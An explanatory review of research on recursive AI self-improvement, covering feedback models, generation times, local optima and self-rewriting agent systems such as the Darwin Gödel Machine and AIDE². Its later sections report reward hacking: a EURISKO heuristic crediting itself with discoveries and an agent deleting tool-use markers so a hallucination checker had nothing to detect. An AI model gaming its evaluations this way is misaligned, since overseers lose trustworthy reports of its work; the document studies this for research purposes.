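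Estimates of software progress are no firmer. In a review of them, Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300 a year, once error margins are included. Some methods give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Continued for a year, that rate would imply a gain of 5¹², or over 200 million times. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Many estimates of λ/β assumed 3 times a year. Using Ho's figure instead would roughly double those estimates, because tenfold growth contains about 2.1 times as many doublings as threefold growth.

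But Ho also thinks that much of this progress may not have come from the kind of research the model requires. Some of it came from better training data, and some may have come from a few old innovations that matter more in larger training runs. He cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern Transformer with an older type of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the efficiency gain would exceed 20,000-fold, mostly from two innovations. A laboratory that kept enlarging its training runs would then record rapid software progress every year even if its researchers discovered nothing new, and that progress would stop when its supply of chips stopped growing.

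The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the last figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. It still suggests that the ratio credits researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which is a serious problem. The small tests that Eth and Davidson rely on are also less reassuring if the best ideas help only at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small models but disappoint in large ones.

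Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still make progress by looking for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were constantly scaling up and had no reason to look for others. Nobody knows how many methods suited to small runs exist. Ho leans towards the view that computing power strongly limits progress, and he now considers an explosion less likely than he did, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something like a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

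Experiments could narrow the range more than further analysis of the same records. Epoch AI suggests removing individual innovations from large training runs to see how much each contributes, and observing how much software progress researchers make when computing is scarce. Laboratories could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, although Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less, and asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both would cost even less. None of these would fully settle the question yet, because they would measure research that people still direct, and the ratio may change when AI does all of it.

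### Following the feedback link by link

A single ratio does not show where a loop is weak. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the feedback into links and give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution, which compares two inputs.)

In their baseline model, feedback takes two paths. Higher software efficiency directly affects how hard the next improvement is to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. To get the strength of the longer path, they multiply the elasticities along it, then add the direct effect. With outside inputs held fixed, software progress accelerates if

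direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → rate of improvement) > 1.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly speeds up improvement by 0.3 per cent and also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 1.2 per cent. The total effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9, so the loop fizzles out. If the 1.2 were 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and the loop would accelerate. Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β and the path through capability has strength λ.

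Because the links multiply, the longer path fails if any one of its links does. The elasticities can also change as the work proceeds, so a loop that passes the test today may fail it next year. One reason is that AI may help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1 per cent more efficient makes training as a whole about 0.5 per cent more efficient. Once the process is ten times as efficient, another 1 per cent adds only about 0.09 per cent. Progress spurts and then stops, unless AI starts to improve the other process too. A low limit on improvement has the same effect. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

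The loop could also accelerate without making AI better at most other things. It needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms. An AI might improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, while its general judgement improved slowly. Outsiders watching the wider economy might then see little sign of an acceleration inside the laboratory. Good data could also run out, though AI may be able to help produce more, for example by designing new training tasks.

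More capable AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to software feedback, so the total can exceed 1 even if software feedback alone does not. The economic loops are slower because selling products and building data centres takes time.

The paper's provisional calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research, which corresponds to λ/β, to be about 1. At that value, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency improves AI enough to double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point would have to increase research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

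They then compare this threshold with the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 at the same time as its coding agent. Estimates from around then of how much AI sped up engineering were not clearly above zero. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

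This result is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. If software efficiency has improved 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, rather than 3-fold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the gain estimated from the same staff survey would exceed. If staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point, below both thresholds. The return to research could also be lower than 1, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

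The staff survey is the weakest part. It covered Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, and it asked about individuals rather than research as a whole. METR says the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in its model. This effect also appears to be getting stronger, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's later informal polls found a 12-fold gain. A rise from 4-fold to 12-fold would pass the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than about eight points higher than the older one, but the polls are very weak evidence.

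### When a gain stops reproducing itself

An epidemic spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of further AI research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process. If reviewers reject much of what AI produces, or good ideas never reach the next model, χ is low. The hardness of the research, σ, is how quickly further progress gets more difficult as capability rises. If the whole expression is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, while below 1 its effects fade. The expression plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, but it separates what strengthens the loop from what weakens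 it.

Suppose *a* is 3 and χ is 0.8, so the realised gain is 2.4. If hardness is 2, the reproduction number is 1.2. A small step forward that makes research 2 per cent harder also makes researchers 2.4 per cent more productive, which more than offsets the added difficulty. If hardness later rises to 4 and the gain stays the same, the reproduction number falls to 0.6. The same step then makes research 4 per cent harder but researchers only 2.4 per cent more productive, so amplification has ended even though the AI is as helpful as before.

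In Burtsev's main example, hardness is 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* runs from 0 for today's capability to 1 for the limit of the current approach to AI. Hardness therefore starts at 2 and reaches 4 halfway. With a steady gain of 2.4, amplification ends when *x* reaches one-sixth. A new approach could move the limit further away, lower the hardness and restart amplification, so amplification might come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

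Burtsev also simulated how long AI would take to reach a broadly human level of capability, halfway to the limit, and a far superhuman level, at *x* = 0.8. In these runs, χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as capability increases.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to human level | Further years to far superhuman level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
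| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The dates are not forecasts, because the 24 years come from older surveys of experts and nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ. But the rows show that a little amplification may be enough to change the timing a lot. When *a* is 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time between the two levels by about 20 years. When *a* is 3, the number rises from 0.75 to only about 1.06 and drops below 1 again well before human level, yet the later interval shrinks from 72 years to 12. A forecast based only on whether the reproduction number is above or below 1 would miss most of these effects.

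Rapid progress is also poor evidence that the reproduction number is above 1. In Burtsev's simplest model, a laboratory that doubles its budget progresses faster, but its reproduction number stays the same because it reaches both better AI and harder problems sooner. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1. A better test would be whether each gain in AI's research ability adds more to research than the last one did, after allowing for the increased difficulty of the problems.

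A group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose an extra unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a unit at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, but if both start with one extra unit, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, a total of 1.1. This gives some support to Hanson's view that progress would come from many organisations learning from one another, although here the learning makes an acceleration more likely. A regulator who checked each laboratory separately could miss the acceleration.

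### Generation time and growth to infinity

Even with a high reproduction number, the time each cycle takes limits how fast improvements compound. If the number is 1.2 and an improvement takes half a year to reach the next model and help with research, two cycles a year multiply a small gain by at most 1.44. More money and researchers bring the gain closer to that limit, but exceeding it requires shorter cycles or a higher reproduction number.

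Growth equations like Jones's hide this delay, because they treat every tiny gain as available at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts the delay back. Let *A*ₙ be capability after *n* trips round the loop, and let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th trip. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date, so that its graph has a vertical asymptote, if and only if two things are true:

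- The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + ... has a finite total.
- *A*ₙ eventually passes every finite level.

The proof has two cases. If the total time is infinite, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the total time is finite, infinitely many trips fit within it, and capability passes every level by the end of that time as long as it has no ceiling.

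Improvement reaches an asymptote only if the times for successive trips around the loop have a finite total. Trips of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2 years, but trips of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have an infinite total, even though they also shrink towards zero. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with a finite total. If AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers, and faster computers make the researchers faster, a first doubling of 2 years leads to others of 1 year, 6 months and so on, and computer speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

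The size of each gain matters little to this result. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each trip squares it, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. If every trip takes a month, capability is about 10³⁰⁸ after ten months, and it stays finite at every later date. If each trip instead adds only 1, but the trips take a month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, capability reaches infinity after two months.

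The squaring example grows faster than any exponential, since each month contains twice as many doublings as the last. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero while its generation time stays at a month. So a shrinking doubling time, the usual sign of an intelligence explosion, does not prove that growth is approaching an asymptote. In Jones's equation, a shrinking doubling time and an asymptote always occur together when λ/β is above 1. Ord shows that this is because the equation treats progress as continuous, and that when the loop has separate steps, growth can easily be faster than exponential without an asymptote.

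Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Eth and Davidson argue that the need to train new models would delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute on the new model. Suppose training and testing a model takes 60 days at first, and each round takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Any number of rounds would then fit into 180 days. But if safety testing keeps every round to at least a week, the rounds stop getting shorter after the seventh, which ends after about 171 days.

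A minimum generation time rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, but not in the looser sense. A laboratory that completed a round every week and gained 10 per cent each time would improve about 140-fold in a year, and growth would still accelerate if the percentage gains kept rising. The minimum generation time limits how many rounds can be completed in a given period, which makes it one of the few parts of the loop that a company or government could control.

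Whether growth counts as accelerating can also depend on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a chess program that gains a steady 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. That is exponential growth, although people sometimes call chess programs' improvement linear because their ratings rise by a similar amount each year. Ord finds no agreed scale for intelligence as a whole, so anyone claiming that capability is growing exponentially, or faster, needs to specify what the numbers measure.

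### Low apples and high apples

The models so far mostly treat AI research as one kind of work that gets harder smoothly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly and cheaply picks the apples it can reach, while people with ladders pick more slowly but can go on to the higher branches. One robot may match a person for the first week, but adding a second robot does little once the low branches are bare.

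METR (2026) measured something close to this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It also compared people with agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than agents for the same money. For example, an agent might find a 2 per cent improvement with $1,000 and hardly anything more with $10,000. People would manage about 0.4 per cent with the smaller budget and 4 per cent with the larger. The horizon would be a little over $5,000, where people would match the agent's improvement.

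In METR's test, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, then levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. The contest's records show a similar difference between human and AI contributions. A new training method that people developed in 2024 cut the time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, while two early contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each by replacing slow pieces of code. The exact horizon is uncertain because the agents' curve comes from a single run and the human cost comes from interviews with contributors. The levelling off matters more for recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that a laboratory can't sustain the loop just by running more copies of the same agent, even if better software makes the copies very cheap.

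A more capable model can find improvements that earlier models could not. Each release should therefore bring a burst of new improvements, followed by a slowdown once the agents have found what they can. In practice the bursts may blur together, because companies release models often and every human discovery gives the agents new improvements to find. Rapid gains just after a release are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and a plateau a few weeks later is equally weak evidence that the self-improvement loop has failed.

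For the loop to sustain itself, the improvements that one model can find must be enough to build a more capable model, which must then find at least as much improvement itself. Saving a few per cent of training time probably isn't enough, since a model trained with slightly more effective computing is only slightly better. A new training method or a new source of data might be. As long as only people find improvements of that kind, how capable the models become depends on people, however many easy improvements the models find. If agents can find the hardest improvements that people can, there is no longer a reason to switch back to human labour, and the earlier plateaus are little guide to what happens next. Running the same contest with each new model would show whether the plateau is rising, and whether it rises by more each time.

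## Testing whether small improvements get stuck

An agent that stops finding improvements, as METR's agents did after a few thousand dollars of work, may be stuck at a local optimum. This is a design that every small change makes worse, even though some larger change would make it better.

Suppose a coding agent can change a file only by rewriting the whole file. Two possible changes are a new tool that replaces a single line and a new instruction to send only the lines that need changing.

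| Tool | Instruction | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 50 |
| New | Old | 45 |
| Old | New | 40 |
| New | New | 60 |

Changing only the tool makes the agent paste whole files into the space for one line, while changing only the instruction makes it send one line and erase the rest of the file. A loop that tries one change at a time and keeps only changes that raise the score rejects both, so the score stays at 50.

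This happens only because the two parts interact. If their effects added up, changes that lose 5 and 10 tasks separately would lose 15 together, and a pair of changes could never help unless at least one helped by itself. A system that is nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, should therefore have fewer local optima of this kind.

The loop could test changes in pairs, but 20 possible changes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It could also keep the version that scores 45 and continue changing it. Alternatively, whoever proposes the changes might notice that the tool and the instruction belong together and change both at once. Random mutation rarely does this, but a language model that reads the code often can, so the risk of getting stuck depends partly on the quality of the proposals.

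### EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which ideas looked promising. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. Lenat argued in *EURISKO* that AM failed because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

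His next program, EURISKO, explored heuristics as well as other subjects. It stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, with separate entries for when the rule applied, what it did and how much it was worth, so one heuristic could inspect and edit another. For instance, one rule proposed more specialised versions of any procedure that had given a few good results but mostly bad ones. That procedure could be a mathematical function, another heuristic or the rule itself. EURISKO also generalised its rules and made new ones by analogy.

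The program's best-known success came in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The journalist George Johnson reported that EURISKO easily won the 1981 tournament and became the top-ranked player in the United States. It had discovered the principles behind its fleet with help from Lenat, who put his own share of the credit at about 60 per cent.

The improvements still tapered off. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* traces the difficulty to how the programs made new ideas. AM made small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a program for a mathematical function often gives another meaningful function. For example, replacing the addition in "add repeatedly" with multiplication gives a way to calculate powers. But a small change to a heuristic written in Lisp almost always gave a useless rule, so nearly every small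 change to a good heuristic made it worse.

Splitting heuristics into separate entries made more of the small changes meaningful, but only for a time. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat had described heuristics as compiled hindsight, and EURISKO had little experience to draw them from. He later concluded that EURISKO lacked general knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to record such knowledge by hand. Language models now have much of that knowledge, which is a reason to expect more from programs that use them to propose changes.

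### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a self-rewriting program that in theory has no local optima. A Gödel machine begins with an ordinary problem solver and a searcher that looks for possible rewrites and for proofs about them. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and what counts as success, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that

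expected reward from rewriting now > expected reward from continuing to search.

The right-hand side includes every rewrite the search might find later. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 1 point a day. Rewrite A would raise this to 1.1 points a day but delete the searcher. If the search continues, in 10 days it will find rewrite B, which earns 1.5 points a day. Switching to A now earns 110 points, while continuing the search earns 10 + 90 × 1.5 = 145, so no valid proof can favour A. If A left the searcher in place, the machine would earn 1.1 points a day for 10 days and 1.5 after that, for a total of 146, and A would pass.

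A rewrite can also change any number of parts at once, so the machine could adopt the new tool and the new instruction together. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its resources and its initial search method. But this doesn't guarantee that the machine will make any rewrites. It has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

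The practical obstacle is that a proof needs an exact description of whatever the rewrite affects. Schmidhuber's easy case is a rewrite that makes part of the searcher twice as fast, which is almost certain to save more time than it takes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case, in which a coding agent gets an extra tool. The tool seems likely to help, but its real effect depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and it may confuse the agent. A better theorem prover would not solve this, because nobody can write axioms that describe how a large neural network will respond to a new tool. Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist.

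### Keeping agents that score worse

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one simple coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system picks high scorers more often and agents with many offspring less often, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

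Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39% | 28% |
| No archive; modifies the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

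The version that always modifies the best agent is a better test of local optima than the version without an archive, because it is closer to the loop that got stuck at 50 in the example. It finished 8 to 10 points behind the full system. The version without an archive did worst, but it continues from its latest working agent even when that agent is worse, so one bad change harms everything after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A greedy search, which always builds on the top scorer, would have skipped both.

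The fourth row of the table is more relevant to recursion. In that test, the starting agent, rather than its improved descendants, made every modification. The SWE-bench score still rose from 20 to 39 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain needed no recursion.

Chance could explain part of these differences, and repeating a run on SWE-bench to check would take about two weeks. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so an 8-point gap there is unlikely to be due to chance alone. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, rather than the 50 tasks in the table, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

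### Choosing agents by their descendants

An archive still needs a rule for choosing which agent to modify next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They calculated the correlation between the score each system uses to rank an agent and the best result among that agent's descendants, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another coding agent that edits itself, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot.

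The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead ranks an agent by the share of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants together. The figures below are made up to show the difference.

| | Own tests | First child | Second child | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 90 of 180 (50%) |

A search that goes by agents' own scores chooses A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B, but its choice is partly random, especially early in a run, so A still has a chance. Family results predicted the best descendant much better than agents' own scores did. The correlations for family results were 0.78 and 0.63 after Wang and colleagues left out the results that would have revealed the answer. A new agent has no descendants, so at first the machine can use only the agent's own test results.

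Better prediction did not clearly lead to better agents. With 800 task evaluations each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved a starting agent from 40 to 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved it to 53.3, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, although some of that difference comes from running tests in parallel without waiting for one another. A larger run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent also did better than its ancestor on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, scoring 40.1 per cent against 34.8.

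Wang and colleagues also prove that a perfect measure of descendants' success would be enough to build a Gödel machine, in a simplified setting where proofs use no resources and only the final agent counts. So the family score is a rough but practical substitute for Schmidhuber's proof that a rewrite will also be good for later rewrites.

Other successors share discoveries between branches of the archive. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one, Group-Evolving Agents, that combines changes from different branches. If one branch had the new tool and another had the new instruction, such a system could reach 60 in one step. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents attempted the same task to find behaviors worth passing on.

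### Rewriting the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a procedure written by people to analyse an agent's failures and choose what to change, and no agent can edit that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes it editable. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. This matters most outside coding, because an agent that gets better at a task such as judging research papers need not get better at rewriting itself, whereas one that gets better at programming probably does.

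One experiment covered two kinds of task. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the scoring rules that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. The figures are medians of five runs on test tasks the agents had not seen.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
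| Meta agent never changes | 0 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The zeros exaggerate the failures. The starting agent failed at paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the full system's gain came from learning the format. The full system's advantage over the versions without an archive or with a fixed meta agent is statistically significant, but its advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not.

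The robot task had a local optimum. The agents had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. A robot can do fairly well by standing tall, but to do better it has to jump, which means bending its legs first. The hand-adapted system often produced agents whose rewards left the robot standing, while the full system's agents almost always got it to jump.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved meta agents to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from changing further. In 50 rounds the evolved agents improved the test score by 0.63, while the original meta agent did not improve it. Moving only the meta agent gave almost the same gain, 0.62, and moving only the task agent gave 0.10. This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving agents and that this skill carries over to other work. Among other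 things, the evolved hyperagents had started to record scores across generations and keep notes. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that an earlier change had over-corrected and left the paper reviewer accepting 94 per cent of submissions.

This result is weaker evidence that the skill compounds. The starting score of zero again came from a formatting failure, so the original meta agent may mainly have lacked the ability to fix it. When the full system ran for 200 rounds on the same grading task, it reached 0.61 from scratch and 0.64 with the transferred hyperagents, a difference that is not statistically significant. The transferred skill sped up early progress but did not clearly change the final score. The experiments also kept the underlying model, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

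### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes the experiment closest to an AI laboratory's own work. The experiment uses AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits the code it is given to improve a score, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains, until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the rewritten agent then does a set of tasks in machine learning, optimisation and harness design.

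Whether a rewrite is kept depends on its average score on data that the research agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so a rewrite can't score higher just by having a larger budget.

In eight days without human help, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more complete runs also made progress, but accepted only two and four rewrites.

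The human-built agent also did the rewriting throughout the main run. It used Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the Gemini 3 Flash that powered the research agents. The improved agents never did the rewriting themselves, so the seven gains came from one agent repeatedly improving another, which is less than full recursion.

The rise in the grade may also exaggerate the improvement, because the highest of many noisy grades tends to be a lucky one. If random error had a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 99 rewrites that changed nothing would still look about 0.025 better on average. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

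| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather simulation) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent are real and extend to weather simulation, which is unlike any of the selection tasks. The final agent also clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but their scores on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are too close to show which is better, and the weather result comes from three runs in which the human-built agent's results varied widely. The last two accepted rewrites clearly improved performance only on ALE-Bench.

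One of the discoveries was a rule for escaping plateaus. The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one draft. The final agent has five strategies, ranging from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites. It usually favours strategies that have done well or that it has seldom tried. Every five steps, it also develops its best solution under a different strategy. This lets it build on a good solution instead of starting over when the same strategy would bring smaller and smaller gains.

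Other ideas for escaping plateaus failed. Exploring more whenever progress stopped gave a grade 0.040 below that of the best agent at that point, and keeping separate populations that occasionally swap solutions gave one 0.021 below. The evidence that the five-step rule helps is indirect, because Srikanth and colleagues can't say which parts of the final agent account for its gains. The final agent also stopped putting its whole history into every prompt, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for further attempts.

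The outer loop had no such rule and always modified the best research agent so far. It still found improvements as late as step 85, so greedy selection doesn't always stall a search early. One likely reason is that a single rewrite could change several parts of the agent at once.

### The ignition test

For the loop to become fully recursive, a better research agent also has to be better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call the ignition test. They started six new runs of 50 steps each from the agent produced at step 47. In three runs the step-47 agent did the rewriting, and in the other three the human-built agent did.

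The average final grade was 0.780 when the step-47 agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. Runs with the step-47 agent came close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for runs with the human-built one. But grades varied too much between runs for three runs with each agent to show whether either is better at rewriting, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Still, it suggests that the step-47 agent isn't much worse at rewriting than an agent that took people two years to develop.

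Both averages are also very close to 0.778, the main run's final grade. Different improvers may finish at about the same grade because something they share limits them, such as Gemini 3 Flash, the budgets or the tasks. If so, the final grade could not distinguish a good improver from a better one, and the number of steps would be a more useful measure. Testing on tasks with more room for improvement would help, as would many more runs, but each grade requires an agent to work through all the tasks several times.

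Even a clear win for the step-47 agent would not have shown that its successor would win too.

### Why loops stall

A long series of failures is weak evidence of a stall. AIDE² accepted about 7 per cent of its proposals. At that rate, the chance that 21 proposals in a row all fail is about 21 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only after about 41 proposals. AIDE² twice had 21 failures in a row and then found another improvement.

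| Cause | Typical sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | New versions are all slight variations on the best one | Keep and develop weaker versions |
| Noisy tests | Accepted changes bring no gain on new tasks | Repeat tests, including those of the current best |
| A gamed evaluator | The score rises but the work gets no better | Hide the checks and grade on separate data |
| A fixed underlying model | Different searches end at about the same score | Use or train a better model |
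| Self-training without an outside signal | Answers become more alike but no more accurate | Add real data or outside checks |

The most direct evidence supports keeping weaker versions, and it comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine's greedy variant and the five repeated runs of *Hyperagents*. So far, the evidence that ranking agents by their descendants reduces the computing needed is clearer than the evidence that it improves the final result.

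Noise in the grades can stall a loop as well as lead it in the wrong direction. Suppose the best agent's true grade is 0.75, but it got 0.77 by luck. A new agent with a true grade of 0.76 will then usually lose to it, and the loop will reject a real improvement. Testing the best agent again would show that its grade was too high, but halving the noise takes four times as many tests.

Programs that rewrite themselves have gamed their evaluations from the start. One of EURISKO's heuristics earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable ideas. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a more elaborate case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from inventing the results of tests they had never run. Their checking program relied on special markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it actually used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after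 only two modifications by removing the markers, which left the checking program with nothing to detect. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67 out of 2.

The checking program was hidden from the agents in that experiment, and gaming was more common when it was visible, so hiding the program helps but is not enough. AIDE² gives stronger support for grading on separate data. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the data the research agents could see, so a loop without hidden data might have kept them.

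Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on code for graphics chips. Such a program may run fast by itself but crash or lose more than half of its speed gain in a real training run. This happened in 55 per cent of 38 cases for the starting agent, 32 per cent for the final agent and 39 per cent for the human-built one. Nobody had selected for this improvement. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited.

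A better underlying model can raise the limit, but the gains from an evolved harness don't always carry over. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent, while the starting agent scored only 19 per cent with the new model. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one point after a similar switch. With Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5, the final AIDE² agent did no better on MLE-Bench than the starting agent, within the margin of error. In each case, people supplied the new model. To raise its own limit, a loop would have to train a new model itself, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues left for later because of the cost.

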